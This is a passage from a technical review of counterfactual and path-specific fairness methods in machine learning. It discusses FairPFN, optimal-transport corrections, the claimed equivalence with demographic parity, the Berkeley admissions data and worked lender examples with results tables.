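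They also prove that one can reach this minimum without training a new predictor. The method is to run the most accurate predictor available on the person's actual record and on the counterfactual record, then average the two outputs, weighting each by its group's share of the population. In the arrests case, a resident of group 0 with U = 1 has X = 1 and a prediction of 2. The counterfactual record has A = 1, X = 2 and a prediction of 3. If the groups are the same size, the fair prediction is 2.5, whichever group the resident is in.

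Under these assumptions, the best predictor trained on U alone would make the same predictions as averaging. In experiments on synthetic data, however, averaging had lower error than training on U, presumably because the label is easier to learn from the recorded features when data is limited.

The counterfactual record is the weak point. Zhou and colleagues show that if its features are off by at most ε, and the predictor's output changes by at most L per unit change in the features, the average remaining effect of A is at most Lε. This bound is small when the predictor is smooth and the errors are small. But nobody can measure ε on real people, and a predictor with a sharp cut-off has no finite L, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

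### Methods that ask for less causal knowledge

Many newer methods still start from a graph. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025), for example, uses one to generate counterfactual records, then trains a predictor on both real and generated records. Other researchers have tried to work with less causal information than a graph provides.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) works at Level 2 and adjusts an existing model's output. Fair K throws away everything in the features that K does not capture, while this method keeps some of it. Among students of about the same estimated ability, it ranks each student by predicted grade within their own group, then replaces the prediction with the average of the groups' predictions at that rank. If the median student at some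 ability level has a predicted grade of 2.8 in one group and 3.2 in another of the same size, both receive 3.0.

They tested the method on the law-school data, with Black and White students as the two groups. The table gives errors and remaining unfairness relative to the unadjusted model, which has a value of 1 for both. Unfairness is the squared distance between the two groups' predictions at the same estimated ability.

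| Method | Relative error | Relative unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Fair K | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
| Adjustment that ignores ability | 1.052 | 0.0880 |
| Generali Lince and colleagues' method | 1.054 | 0.0091 |

The new method lost less accuracy than Fair K and removed about 99% of the measured unfairness. The adjustment that ignores ability and only equalises the groups' overall distributions already removed about 91%. When a neural network rather than the Level 2 model estimated ability, the new method's error was almost the same as the unadjusted model's, but 20% of the unfairness remained.

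The method needs a known formula that recovers ability from X and A, and ability must be independent of A, but it does not need a full set of equations. Two test scores cannot determine a student's ability exactly, so in practice the formula gives an estimate. The criterion is also a little weaker than the original, because the counterfactual draws new values for chance influences, such as a noisy neighbour who spoilt a student's homework, whereas the three-step calculation keeps them. Two predictions for the same student can therefore differ, as long as their distributions match.

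*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network that does not require a causal graph from the user. The network was pretrained on about 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each model, a program generated a dataset in which A influenced the features and the label, then generated the labels again with all arrows out of A removed. The network learned to predict the second set of labels from the first dataset. It can make predictions on a new table of real data without further training, once the user specifies which column is A.

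On 600 synthetic datasets with known causal effects, FairPFN was Pareto-optimal 40% of the time, meaning that no competing method was better on accuracy or fairness without being worse on the other. Some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. FairPFN's errors were larger on datasets with fewer than 250 records. On the law-school and Adult income data, changing race moved its average prediction by less than 0.01.

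An individual's prediction can change by more than the average. For the law-school data, the largest change in anyone's predicted probability was below 0.05. For the Adult data, Robertson and colleagues give the largest change as below 0.2 in the text but as 0.75 in a figure caption. If the caption is right, at least one person's predicted chance of a high income changed by 75 percentage points. All these results on real data also depend on the causal graph that Robertson and colleagues had to assume to generate the counterfactuals for the test.

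FairPFN still faces the problem of the lender's two stories, in which group membership either shortens credit histories or is only correlated with them. Both stories can produce identical tables, and FairPFN would then have to return identical predictions. Predictions that correct credit histories for group would be appropriate in the first story, but in the second they would introduce an effect of group where there was none.

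In the artificial training data, A is by assumption always a single yes/no attribute with no causes of its own. When Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on data with several protected attributes or with causes of A, it behaved like an ordinary classifier and did not remove the protected attributes' effects. On the law-school data, it reduced the effect of race, but its predictions became more strongly correlated with sex. A user therefore still has to know that A has no causes associated with the other columns, which is doubtful for race.

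Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, use a language model to generate the counterfactual records. They give it a person's record, ask what the record would look like if A had been different, and tell it to change only features that A could plausibly influence. For comparison, they also make records in which only A changes. They use the pairs of original and counterfactual records to find where a prediction network represents A, and adjust the network's internal activity to weaken A's effect on the output. They report better counterfactual fairness on several prediction tasks.

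Anderson and colleagues say the framework needs no prior causal model, but they acknowledge that its success depends on the causal model implied by the generated records. This implied model is harder to inspect than a graph because it exists only as the language model's answers about one person at a time. To find out whether it includes an effect of race on education, an auditor would have to compare many pairs of records and see whether education changes.

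## Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to equal rates between groups

Even methods that don't require a causal graph get a causal model from some source, such as a language model's answers. An auditor wouldn't need one if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, which anyone can check from a list of predictions and group memberships. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are equivalent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the equivalence as proved and objects to both criteria on the same grounds. However, one direction of the equivalence holds under an assumption that many datasets violate, and the other is false even when that assumption is true.

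### The two theorems

The first theorem is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. By definition, the prediction for each person in group 0 has the same distribution with A at 0 as with A at 1. Averaged over the group, the actual predictions therefore have the same distribution as the predictions its members would have received with A changed to 1. If the background variables U are independent of A, group 0 with A changed to 1 would have the same distribution as the real group 1. So the two groups' actual predictions have the same distribution.

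Conversely, the second theorem shows that any predictor that satisfies parity can be modified to be counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter define the background variable, u, as the predictor's own output. Parity makes u independent of A, as they require of a background variable. The modified predictor outputs u, which is the original prediction, so changing A does not change it.

This modification does not change any prediction. Under this construction, a lender's policy of approving the 40% of group 1 with the longest credit histories and a random 40% of group 0 counts as counterfactually fair. Silva says the error comes from confusing a mathematical construct with a variable that has causal meaning. Background variables help to produce a person's features, and calling an output u does not show what those features would have been if the person had belonged to another group. Rosenblatt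 and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness under a causal model specified in advance. In their theorem, they choose the model to suit the predictor, which an auditor is not free to do.

For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, some causal model fits the data on the protected attribute A and the features and makes the predictor counterfactually fair. One such model pairs people in group 0 with people in group 1 who receive the same prediction, and treats each person's features as the other's counterfactual features. This pairing is possible because, under parity, each prediction is equally common in both groups. But other pairings fit the same data equally well, and most of them make the predictor counterfactually unfair.

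### The law-school comparison

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six ways of predicting first-year grades from the law-school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. Two were simple corrections to the predictions of an ordinary regression. One rescales each group's predictions to match the mean and spread of predictions for the whole population. The other takes each person's rank within their group and gives them the prediction at that rank in the whole population. The p-values come from a test of whether the groups' predictions rank equally high, and a small value is evidence that they do not.

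| Method | p-value | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on everything | below 0.001 | 0.881 |
| Regression without race and sex | below 0.001 | 0.933 |
| Estimated knowledge (Level 2) | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Remainders of test scores and grades (Level 3) | below 0.001 | 0.908 |
| Rescaling within groups | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Matching ranks | 0.998 | 0.921 |

They conclude that the simple corrections beat the published methods on fairness and accuracy. The corrections have lower errors than Level 2 but higher errors than Level 3. The comparison also treats the corrections as fair because they satisfy parity, which assumes the disputed equivalence. The second row represents the Level 1 of Kusner and colleagues, who believe that race and sex affect test scores and grades, but it still uses both.

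The Level 3 row is the most informative. If the remainders were background variables independent of race and sex, predictions built from them would satisfy parity. Kusner and colleagues point out in an appendix that data can refute this consequence of their assumptions. The data refuted it here, which counts against the additive equations that produced the remainders.

Level 2 and the two corrections all passed the parity test, yet they ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter found this surprising, and argue that a fair method should keep the original order within each group. Silva replies that methods using different information will disagree about individuals when the data are noisy, and shows that the ordinary regression's ranking also matched students' actual grades poorly. One would also expect this disagreement if counterfactual fairness and parity were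 not equivalent, because parity fixes how many people in each group receive a given prediction but not which people.

### When a fair predictor has unequal rates

The first theorem holds only if A is unconfounded among the people in the data. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for models of the Berkeley case that have no confounding, and concludes that a valid test of parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness in these models. A large enough gap between the groups' rates is then enough to reject counterfactual fairness, without specifying any structural equations.

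Counterfactual fairness does not imply equal rates between groups when there is confounding. In the second story about the lender, region rather than group determines credit history. A model that uses only credit history is therefore counterfactually fair, even though it predicts default for 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1.

Selection can have the same effect. Fawkes and colleagues prove that when an attribute A is unconfounded in the general population, the truly counterfactually fair predictors all satisfy parity if and only if A remains unconfounded after selection. In the earlier disability example, the counterfactually fair predictor gives disabled applicants an average of 80 and the rest 70, while the usual fitted model gives both groups 75. An auditor who insisted on parity would reject the correct predictor and approve the one that underrates disabled applicants.

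### Why equal rates do not make a predictor fair

Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that gives applicants a test on which men and women do equally well. It offers jobs to half the applicants regardless of their scores. From the other half, it hires men with high scores and women with low scores. The company hires 75% of each sex, yet half the applicants would have gotten the opposite decision if their sex had been different. Comparing the hiring rates of men and women with similar scores would reveal this policy.

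Silva gives a counterexample that no breakdown would expose. Let X(0) and X(1) be the test scores a person would have with A at 0 and at 1. Across the population, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A is unconfounded. The predictor standardises each score within its group, which here changes nothing, so Ŷ = X. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, and parity holds exactly. (The published version sets both means to 1, but its formula is the one for means of 0.)

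Now take a person in group 0 with X = 2. Their prediction is 2. The score they would have had in group 1 follows a normal distribution with

mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ².

If ρ = 1, the mean is 2 and the variance is 0. The person would certainly have scored 2 in group 1 as well, and the same holds for everyone else, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.75. There is about an 88% chance that the person's prediction would have been lower in group 1, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

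Nobody can find out which case is real, because ρ is the correlation between one person's two scores, X(0) and X(1), and only one of them ever exists. Even an experiment that assigned A at random would reveal X(0) for some people and X(1) for others, and ρ would not affect the normal distribution of either set of scores.

Parity does imply counterfactual fairness under much stronger assumptions. Suppose X = A + ε, where each person's error ε stays the same whatever their value of A. A linear predictor λ₁A + λ₂X then equals (λ₁ + λ₂)A + λ₂ε. Parity requires λ₁ + λ₂ to be zero, so the predictor reduces to λ₂ε, which A does not affect. Silva stresses that this result depends on the shared error. If each value of A came with its own error, the data could look the same, but parity would no longer imply counterfactual fairness.

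Even when both groups share the error term ε, parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness for every predictor. If ε is symmetric around zero, a predictor that returns ε in group 0 and −ε in group 1 satisfies parity, but changing a person's group would reverse their rank. Parity does imply counterfactual fairness if the prediction rises with ε in both groups, because people with the same ε must then receive the same prediction.

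### Three contexts with three different criteria

Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the right group criterion to compare with counterfactual fairness depends on how the data came to associate A with the label, so it is not always parity.

They make three assumptions. First, A has no causes in the graph and shares no causes with other variables. Second, the association between A and the label is "purely spurious", meaning that once we know A, the features carry information about the label only through the part that A does not affect. Third, the graph is faithful, meaning that no causal effects cancel exactly. In their framework, a counterfactually fair predictor uses only the features that A does not affect.

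| Source of the association | Example | Corresponding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error in the label | Race affects whether police record a crime, but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Illness and income both affect who gets a lab test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Financial records and group both affect who uses a bank | Calibration |

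With measurement error, race distorts the recorded label but is not connected to the unaffected features. A predictor built only from those features is independent of race, so it satisfies demographic parity.

Selection on the label can create a correlation between group and label. Suppose half of the rich and half of the poor have a disease, and a lab marker is positive in 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, whatever their income. Every ill person and every healthy rich person gets tested, but only a quarter of healthy poor people do. Among those tested, 50% of the rich and 80% of the poor are ill, so the marker is positive for 50% of the rich and 74% of the poor. Demographic parity fails, although income does not affect anyone's marker. Equalized odds holds, because the marker is still positive in 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups.

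With selection on the predictors, the unaffected features differ between the groups in the data, but knowing A doesn't help predict the label once we know those features. This gives calibration, provided that the prediction keeps the information the features give about the label. A yes/no prediction may lose some of that information. Suppose a bank's customers each have a 60% or a 90% chance of repaying, based on their records, and its model predicts repayment for all of them. If group 1's customers are evenly split and group 0's all have the better record, 75% of group 1 and 90% of group 0 repay. The prediction is counterfactually fair but not calibrated, while a score of 0.6 or 0.9 would be both. Anthis and Veitch state the result for yes/no classifiers without this condition.

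They tested the correspondences on the Adult income data by adding an invented protected attribute, assigning it at random, and letting it alter one feature. They then introduced each kind of bias and measured how far a counterfactually fair predictor departed from each criterion.

| Bias introduced | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
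| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the expected gap is close to zero. The fair predictor could also be more accurate than an ordinary model on data without the bias. With measurement error, the fair predictor was 77% accurate on the biased records, compared with 83% for the ordinary model. On data without the bias, the fair predictor was 82% accurate and the ordinary model 80%.

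Anthis and Veitch call these correspondences equivalences, and suggest that developers could achieve counterfactual fairness by enforcing the matching group criterion. Inferring counterfactual fairness from the group criterion depends on faithfulness, an assumption that excludes Silva's counterexample, where A changes individual scores but not their distribution when ρ = 0.5. Faithfulness is also least plausible where a developer would want to rely on it, because training a model to satisfy parity can mean adjusting it until the effects of A cancel.

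The "purely spurious" condition also excludes many ordinary cases. In the lender's first story, group membership (A) shortens credit histories and short histories lead to default, so a feature that A affects carries information about the label.

### Equal rates among people of equal ability

Generali Lince and colleagues prove that their version of counterfactual fairness, which keeps a student's ability fixed but redraws luck, is equivalent to a stricter kind of parity. The actual and counterfactual predictions amount to predictions for two randomly drawn students of the same ability, one from each group. The criterion therefore holds exactly when the groups' predictions have the same distribution at every level of ability. Because the theory assumes that ability is independent of A, this condition implies ordinary parity, but the converse does not hold.

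In their synthetic data, ability raises the recorded feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A method that equalised only the overall distributions eliminated the gap between the groups but left 25% of the original model's unfairness among people of equal ability. On the law-school data, with a neural network estimating ability, the same method removed 99% of the overall gap but made the unfairness at equal ability 16.6 times as large.

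The law-school figures also raise doubts about the estimate of ability. A predictor that used only this estimate kept 69% of the overall gap between Black and White students. If the estimate had been independent of race, as the theory requires, the predictor's gap should have been close to zero.

In Silva's example, suppose ρ is 0.5 because X(0) and X(1) each combine a shared ability with separate luck in equal parts, and the file also records ability. The predictor Ŷ = X now passes Generali Lince and colleagues' criterion, which redraws luck, because people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores in both groups. It still fails the original definition, which treats a person's actual luck as part of the evidence. Generali Lince and colleagues' criterion is easier to test because it does not depend on whether the luck behind one person's score would have carried over to the other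 group.

### Equal averages and separate causal routes

An auditor may also want the direct, indirect and spurious effects to each be zero. In their fair prediction theorem, Plečko and Bareinboim show that parity rarely achieves this. They consider linear models that follow the standard fairness model, with a yes/no protected attribute and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For each model, they take the linear predictor with the smallest squared error among those whose average prediction is the same in both groups.

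The probability that this predictor has no direct, indirect or spurious effect is zero. For any given number of covariates and mediators, there is some tolerance ε such that all three effects are within ε of zero in at most a quarter of the models. The theorem does not give a usable value for ε, so an auditor cannot tell from it how large the remaining effects are likely to be.

The gap between the groups is the sum of contributions from the three routes, and parity requires only that they sum to zero. Let W = A + U and Y = A + W. The best predictor with equal averages is W − A, in which a direct contribution of −1 offsets a contribution of +1 through W. This predictor equals U, so it is counterfactually fair even though both routes contribute to it. If W were correlated with A but not caused by it, the same predictor would not be counterfactually fair, because raising A by 1 would lower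 each person's prediction by 1.

Plečko and Bareinboim also applied three standard methods for enforcing parity to the COMPAS data. One reweights the training records, one constrains training, and one adjusts the cut-offs afterwards. All three greatly reduced the gap between racial groups, but none eliminated all the causal effects behind it.

### Which inferences an auditor may draw

Group comparisons are mainly useful for refuting counterfactual fairness, and an auditor still needs a causal graph to know which comparison applies. Each inference in the table also requires a gap too large to be explained by sampling error, except the one in the last row, which requires a sample large enough to detect a gap.

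| Finding | What it implies | What the auditor must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity fails | Not counterfactually fair | A is unconfounded among the people in the data |
| Equalized odds fails | Not counterfactually fair | A and the label are associated only through selection on the label |
| Calibration fails | Not counterfactually fair | The association comes only from selection on the predictors, and the score keeps all that the unaffected features reveal about the label |
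| Parity fails among people of equal ability | Not fair under the version that redraws luck | The measure of ability is correct, and ability is independent of A |
| Demographic parity holds | Counterfactually fair | A is unconfounded, a single error determines each person's features in both groups, and the prediction rises with that error in both |

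## Judging some causal routes and allowing others

Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness both count the protected attribute's total effect against a predictor, through every causal route. Many people would excuse some of that effect, and researchers usually cite graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 as an example. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* recounts that the university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within each department and found no significant difference. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

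### The gap within departments

A public file covers the six largest departments.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

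If no hidden factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in, the direct effect of sex is the change in the women's overall admission rate when each woman is given the men's rate in the department she chose. The women's rate moves from 30.4% to 30.2%, so almost all of the 14-point gap runs through the choice of department.

The effect is larger for men. If each man were admitted at the women's rate in his department, the men's overall rate would rise from 44.5% to 51.6%. Most of this increase comes from Department 1, where the women's admission rate was 20 points higher than the men's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Department 1 barely affects the calculation for women because only 6% of them applied there, compared with 31% of the men. The direct effect for women can therefore be near zero even when one department treats the sexes very differently.

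### Hidden causes of department choice and admission

Another statistician, William Kruskal, objected that comparisons within departments can mislead if some other factor, such as an applicant's home state, affects both the choice of department and the decision. For instance, if the women who applied to a department were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates there would hide discrimination against the women.

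*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for such factors and turns the hypothesis that sex has no direct effect on admission into a statistical test. For every department d, the data must satisfy

max P(d, admitted | A) + max P(d, rejected | A) ≤ 1,

where each maximum is the larger of the men's and the women's figure. The reasoning is short. If sex has no direct effect, each person would get a fixed result from department d, whichever sex they were. The applicants it admitted, of either sex, can't outnumber the people it would admit, as a share of the population, and the same goes for rejections. Those two shares add up to 1. The paper also proves the converse, that any data satisfying the inequalities fit some model without a direct effect.

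The paper tested the six departments by drawing a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated an inequality. It concludes that fairness in this case is "undecidable" because the data fit a model with no direct effect but also fit models with one.

Any pattern of admissions would have passed this test, because applications were spread so widely across departments. Department 3 has the largest sum, 0.32. If it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would still have been only 0.44, because it received 12% of the men's applications and 32% of the women's. The paper also gives limits on the direct effect within a department. For Department 1, these work out at 84 percentage points against women and 80 points in their favour. To learn more, an auditor would need data on the hidden factors, such as applicants' preparation.

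### Whether department choice excuses the gap

Measuring the effect of gender on admission through department choice, however accurately, does not settle whether that effect is acceptable. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, argue that the answer depends on whether the college's responsibility or society's is in question. The college may be entitled to reject women at a higher rate because more of them applied to competitive departments. Society may still have treated women unfairly if it discouraged them from applying elsewhere. And if the college lowered admission rates in departments because women chose them, the route from department to admission would be unfair too.

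These judgements also affect which statistical criteria are suitable. If every route from A to the label is unfair, Chiappa and Isaac recommend demographic parity. If every route is fair, equalized odds or calibration may be suitable. If even one route is unfair, neither is suitable, because a perfect predictor satisfies both while reproducing the unfair effect. They think this undercuts the argument over which of the two criteria COMPAS should meet. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so race can affect who has a recorded rearrest, and neither criterion tests whether that effect is fair.

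### One forbidden and one allowed route

To see what different methods do about a forbidden route, suppose a lender records X, years of credit history, I, income in tens of thousands of dollars, and Y, a rating of how well each borrower repaid:

X = 4 + 2A + U₁,  I = 3 + A + U₂,  Y = X + 3I + U₃.

The two groups are the same size, and the background variables are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The auditor allows the route through income but forbids the route through credit history, because earlier lenders turned away members of group 0.

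The path-specific effect along the forbidden route is the change in Y when A goes from 0 to 1 for credit history only. With A at 0 everywhere, history averages 4, income averages 3 and the rating averages 4 + 9 = 13. Setting A to 1 for history alone gives an average rating of 6 + 9 = 15, so the forbidden effect is 2. Setting A to 1 for income alone gives an average rating of 4 + 12 = 16, so the allowed effect is 3. Chiappa and Isaac derive a shortcut for linear models, which is to multiply the coefficients along each route and add up the products for the routes of interest. Here the products are 2 × 1 = 2 for the forbidden route and 1 × 3 = 3 for the allowed one.

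Routes are harder to sort if they overlap. If each year of credit history also raised income by 0.1, a third route would run from group through history and income to the rating, with an effect of 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. It would pass through one variable the auditor objects to and one the auditor accepts.

### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* offers two ways to sort routes by naming variables. The sceptical way is to forbid every route from A that doesn't pass through a resolving variable, which is a variable that A influences in a way we accept. If a route from A reaches a variable without passing through a resolving one, that variable shows unresolved discrimination. Department choice could be a resolving variable at Berkeley. Income is one for this lender, so the third route is allowed because it goes through income.

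The benevolent way allows every route unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy would not change the distribution of predictions:

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

The practical difference is that the sceptic forbids causal routes through variables nobody thought to list, while the benevolent auditor allows them. An advantage of using proxies is that an experimenter can change a proxy such as a name, but can't change someone's race.

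Both constraints restrict the prediction but not the label. Without A as an input, the lender's model can block the forbidden route only by giving credit history no weight. If the model can use A, it can keep credit history and subtract 2 for members of group 1, which cancels the forbidden effect. A rule that hides A from the model therefore forces it to drop a useful feature.

The repaired predictor has an arrow straight from A, so it still shows unresolved discrimination under the paper's own definition, which depends on which routes exist, even if their effects cancel. The paper avoids this problem for proxies by defining discrimination through an intervention, and an auditor would do well to treat forbidden routes the same way.

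### Predicting from a nearby fair distribution

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) constrain the distribution of the label instead. They define discrimination as a path-specific effect of A on Y along forbidden routes, and they fit a model of the data by maximum likelihood while keeping this effect within set limits. The fitted model approximates a "fair world", the distribution closest to the real one among those that meet this constraint.

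For the lender, the forbidden effect is the product of two coefficients, so setting either one to zero removes it. The model fits the data better when the coefficient for group's effect on credit history is zero than when the one for history's effect on the rating is zero. In the fair world that results from the better-fitting choice, both groups have an average credit history of 5 years.

New applicants, however, come from the real world, where the forbidden effect has already shaped their credit histories. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls this a key difficulty of the method. To handle it, Nabi and Shpitser ignore an applicant's own values of the affected features and average over the values people would have in the fair world. The lender's prediction becomes 5 + 3I, so applicants with the same income get the same prediction whether they have one year of credit history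 or nine. Nabi and Shpitser regard some loss of information like this as unavoidable.

They tried the method on two datasets and limited the odds ratio for the forbidden effect to between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect.

| Data | Forbidden routes | Odds ratio before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race straight to reoffending | 1.3 | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Adult income | Sex straight to income, and through marital status | 3.16 | 82% | 72% |

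The COMPAS result is encouraging, because simply removing race from the model lowered accuracy further, to 64.0%. The Adult result is poor, because predicting a low income for everybody would have been more accurate. About 76% of the people in that dataset have low incomes.

How well the constraint works also depends on how accurately the effect is estimated. In a simulation, Nabi and Shpitser used a wrong equation for the outcome and constrained the direct effect to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. By a more robust estimate, the effect in the constrained model was still 3.07, about what it had been at the start.

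To assess Northpointe's proprietary score, they fitted a stand-in model that predicts a high COMPAS score from prior convictions, age and sex, and reported a direct effect of race with an odds ratio of 2.1. But the stand-in doesn't take race as an input, so race has no direct effect on its predictions. The 2.1 comes from a wider model in which race may still affect the score when those inputs are held fixed. It may be informative about the real score, which uses many other inputs, but it doesn't describe the stand-in.

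### Correcting only the affected features

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object to discarding an applicant's credit history when unfairness affects only part of it, and correct it instead. They use the usual three-step counterfactual calculation, but change A only along the forbidden arrows.

For example, if an applicant in group 0 has 5 years of history and an income of 4, the first equation gives U₁ = 5 − 4 = 1. With group 1 as the baseline, the corrected history is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the prediction rises from 17 to 19. Income stays at 4 because the auditor allows its route. If history also raised income, the extra two years would raise the corrected income by 0.2. The third route therefore counts as forbidden here, although the resolving-variable rule allowed it.

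The constraint applies to the prediction, but every coefficient in the correction comes from a model of the label. The next table applies the three approaches to the lender. The correction in the last row averages over both groups as baselines, as Chiappa and Gillam did in an experiment where neither sex was a suitable baseline.

| Method | Prediction | Effect of A outside income | Effect of A through income | Mean squared error |
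|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | X + 3I | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| No unresolved discrimination, A withheld | 3.6 + 3.4I | 0 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| No unresolved discrimination, A available | X − 2A + 3.4I − 0.4 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Nabi and Shpitser | 5 + 3I | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Chiappa and Gillam | X − 2A + 3I + 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.0 |

All four fair predictors block the forbidden route, but in two of them the effect along the allowed route is 3.4 instead of 3. Income is evidence of group, and group is evidence of credit history, so a regression barred from using the history effect directly recovers some of it through income. An auditor who checked only that the forbidden effect was zero would miss the increase. These two predictors would fail the weak form of business necessity, which permits no more than the label's own effect along an allowed route.

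Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on the Berkeley data after adding a direct bias in favour of men. A model that used both sex and department was 71.6% accurate, compared with 67.9% for one that used only department and 67.1% for theirs. On the Adult data, with the same forbidden routes as before, accuracy fell from about 83% to about 80%, a far smaller loss than Nabi and Shpitser's.

Their correction depends on recovering the background variables correctly. If the assumed equation for credit history is wrong, the recovered U₁ differs between groups and brings back part of the effect the correction was meant to remove. They therefore penalized any such difference during training. On the Adult data, longer training with this penalty eventually lowered accuracy to 74%, no better than always predicting the same outcome.

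It is easy to use the label's graph by mistake when defining this criterion, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) does. Its definition lists the unfair routes from A to the label Y, holds every feature off those routes fixed, and requires that changing A leave the prediction Ŷ unchanged. In the red-car example the list is empty, so the definition holds the taste for red cars fixed. Under a literal reading, the unfair predictor passes and the fair one fails. Listing the unfair routes to Ŷ instead would avoid the mistake.

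### When a route's effect cannot be identified

Kruskal's objection is an instance of a general problem: a hidden common cause of a mediator and the label can make the direct effect impossible to compute from the data. Another obstacle arises even without hidden variables. Suppose the lender's auditor allows the route from group through history to income, but forbids the one from history straight to the rating. The counterfactual then needs two credit histories for the same person, the one they would have in group 1 to work out their income and the one they would have in group 0 to work out their rating. Nobody has both, so the data don't show how the two histories are related. The effect can still be computed in the linear model, where it is a product of coefficients, but without equations of that kind the data don't determine it.

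Chiappa and Gillam summarise Shpitser's rule, which covers both cases. Variables linked by hidden causes belong to the same district, and every other variable has a district of its own. The data cannot separate the effects of a chosen route and an unchosen one if the first variables they reach after A are in the same district. In the Berkeley example, a hidden cause of department and admission puts both in one district. The direct route reaches admission first and the indirect route reaches department first, so the direct effect is not identified.

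Nabi and Shpitser suggest three remedies.

- Measure the hidden cause, or a good substitute for it.
- Constrain a larger bundle of routes whose combined effect the data do identify. This limits the forbidden effect only if the effects in the bundle all have the same sign, since otherwise they can cancel.
- Compute upper and lower bounds on the effect, where somebody has derived them.

They reject a fourth option, proposed by Zhang, Wu and Wu, which is to delete arrows from the graph until the effect can be computed. They argue that a correction in the altered graph gives no assurance about the world the original graph described. That seems right, and the same objection applies to any auditor who would drop a hidden cause because it is inconvenient.

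Predictions are easier to audit than labels because a hidden factor that affects both department choice and admission has no arrow into Ŷ. The auditor can find the direct effect by rerunning the model, and needs to know only how A changes the inputs to find the indirect effect. Hidden causes can still complicate the audit if they link an input on a judged route to one on an allowed route. If a lender approves only people with both a long history and a high income, for example, the auditor has to know how often the same person would have a long history in one group and a high income in the other.

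### What changing the name on a CV tests

Auditors often test for discrimination without a causal model by changing the name on an application. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs that were identical except for names suggesting different races, and compared how many callbacks each received. Nabi and Shpitser say the name in such experiments stands in for race as a direct cause of the decision.

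Everything else on the CV stays the same, so the experiment holds every mediator fixed. A difference in callbacks is good evidence of a direct effect of the name. Finding no difference doesn't rule out effects of race through schools, gaps in employment or previous job titles, even by routes the auditor would forbid. The lender's ordinary regression, X + 3I, would pass a similar test, although 2 of the 5 points by which group changes its predictions come through the forbidden route.

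To test that route, the auditor would also have to lengthen the applicant's credit history by two years. The two-year figure comes from a causal model, and the name-changing experiment was meant to avoid needing one. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) reports that Lily Hu applies the constitution objection here too, because she thinks race cannot change while everything else stays constant.

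### Who decides which routes count

None of the methods determines which causal routes to allow. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves that choice to ethical standards and the particular setting, as does nearly all the other work. Nabi and Shpitser note that a strength test may be a fair reason to hire more men for construction work but not for accounting. For a construction job, they would allow the route from gender through the test, and forbid both the direct route and any effect of how many children an applicant has. But the formula they print constrains the route through the test, which they meant to allow, so it helps to write out in words which arrows a formula changes.

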